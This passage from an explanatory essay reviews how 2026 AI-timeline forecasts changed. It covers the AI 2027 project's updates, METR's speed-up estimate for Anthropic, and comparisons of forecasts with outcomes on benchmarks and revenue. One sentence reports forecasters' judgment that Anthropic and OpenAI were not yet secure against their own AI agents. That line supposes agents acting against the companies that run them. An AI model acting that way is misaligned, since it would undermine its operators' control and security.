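Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and the time horizon all gave similar dates. The agreement is modest evidence at best, because he chose the settings for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters might have been subconsciously biased toward settings that confirmed their existing views. The forecasters still disagreed widely. Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030. All these dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

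eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* gives the figures that circulated in January, which are longer than August's and put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. In September, the AI 2027 website still linked to the January forecasts as its latest. Someone who relied on either source in October would have missed two revisions that together brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder about two years closer.

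### The forecast of November 2026

In the project's next update, on November 10, all participating forecasters predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Both milestones come after the Automated Coder, so comparing dates alone understates the change.

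The biggest reason was METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which Lifland and colleagues converted into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, and the other versions gave even lower chances.

The forecasters responded in two ways. They kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. They also made several simpler projections:

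| What they extrapolated | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extra uplift from each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The results are not fully independent, because several depend on measurements or staff reports from Anthropic. If outsiders misjudge that company's progress, the error could shift more than one result. The February 2027 date comes from a model whose main prediction had just failed. The forecasters kept the model's structure and selected the few simulations that fit. When they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates became later. They called their analysis of what had gone wrong highly preliminary.

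In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought many people were overreacting to METR's report after ignoring earlier signs that pointed the same way. He also reported that Dwarkesh Patel, who had considered the lack of continual learning a reason for longer timelines, now expected superintelligence by 2030.

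### How AI 2027 compares with events

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a pace for each of the scenario's detailed predictions, where 100% means that progress matched the scenario and 50% means that it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 65%. They raised this to about 75% with data up to July 2026, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

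At a pace of 65%, a year of real progress covers about eight months of the scenario. That pace is an average, and individual measures varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue (its current rate extended over a full year) was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The company reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

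The grade for the time horizon depends heavily on which prediction is used. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 104% of the pace of a central path in the project's April 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace of the curve the project had published, which contained an error.

AI's contribution to AI research was furthest behind. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this contribution was only 17% of its predicted level. It also fairly criticized the February grade of 65% for mostly reflecting measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction, which are weak evidence of what AI does in real work. By November, however, the project described AI's contribution to research as five months ahead of the scenario. Actual progress may explain some of this reversal, but the estimate also came from a new source. AI's contribution to research is the measure most relevant to the forecast, but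 it is also one of the least certain, and METR itself would not have been surprised by a much smaller acceleration.

Some of the scenario's errors cannot be measured as faster or slower progress. In the scenario, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the forecasters saw no sign of this. The leading American company in the scenario is also secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, but in August the forecasters judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against their own AI agents.

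### What other forecasters expected

Most other forecasters expected less progress than AI 2027 predicted. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared events with forecasts by superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events), AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

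| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
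| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast, from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, was wrong by almost three decades. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

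Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a good rule would have been to assume that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. One of the companies' boldest forecasts, Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, has not yet reached its deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%.

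Todd gives two reasons for forecasting slower progress than occurred. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

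Some of Todd's figures come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute found the same pattern. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best LiveCodeBench Pro score to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed. The institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters expected a larger impact from AI than they had nine months earlier.

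But "almost everyone" is too strong for benchmarks in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined the forecasts of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, where they expected 88% and the best model scored 81%. They were too pessimistic about computer use (60% forecast on OSWorld, about 73% achieved) and cybersecurity (62% forecast on Cybench, 82% achieved).

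The forecasters' largest errors were about effects outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Even people who expected very rapid progress underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

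Revenue also grew faster than in the AI 2027 scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by then. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Large effects on GDP and employment had not appeared by October 2026, and most forecasters, including Todd, had not expected them so soon. Both those who expect AGI soon and those who expect a long effort can therefore claim that the economy has behaved as they predicted.

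### Whether the record rules out a decade

Karpathy's ten-year forecast runs until 2035, so one year of results can test his reasons but not the forecast itself. He expected the ten years after 2025 to bring roughly as much change as the ten before, and forecasters who assumed something similar made poor predictions. METR's original trend implied that agents would reach a 50% time horizon of one working month in 2030. Agents had reached about a week by September 2026, and if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a month in spring 2027.

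Success on benchmarks does not settle the dispute, because people can predict the same scores but disagree about what they mean. In Epoch AI's analysis, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. Someone who expects a long effort because benchmarks measure little of what real jobs require may still predict high scores.

Most of the forecasts that have come due, including those about FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and unsolved mathematics, were about capability rather than the reliability of agents.

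The 80% time horizon comes closer to measuring the reliability needed for practical work, since an agent has to succeed at most of its attempts. But METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR's task suite is far too small to measure a 99% horizon, which would take about 300 varied tasks for each range of lengths, so forecasts based on its data provide little information about the reliability such work requires.

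A coding forecast may not apply to other jobs. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. Even within software, doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work a company can automate. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix.

Revenue is better evidence of usefulness, because customers have chosen to pay. It does not show whether they supervise the agents, since a company may pay for an assistant whose work it has to check. The share of tasks done with AI's help does not show this either. Employment figures would be more informative if agents began replacing many people, but a lack of job losses may only mean that companies are slow to change.

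AI 2027 made one direct prediction about dependability, that the agents of mid-2025 would be impressive in selected examples but "in practice unreliable". This agrees with what Karpathy said in October 2025. It is too early to judge the prediction about continual learning because the scenario places that ability in early 2027, as AI Futures Project has pointed out.

The Automated Coder will be a partial test when it arrives. A company might prefer AI to its human programmers because the AI is so fast and cheap that the company can discard many failed attempts, so the milestone does not require an agent that rarely makes mistakes. TED-AI would be a more convincing test because it has to match top experts at nearly everything, including work that no program can check. Patel's forecast about a small business's taxes, which he gave even odds of coming true by 2028, is a smaller but more direct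 test.
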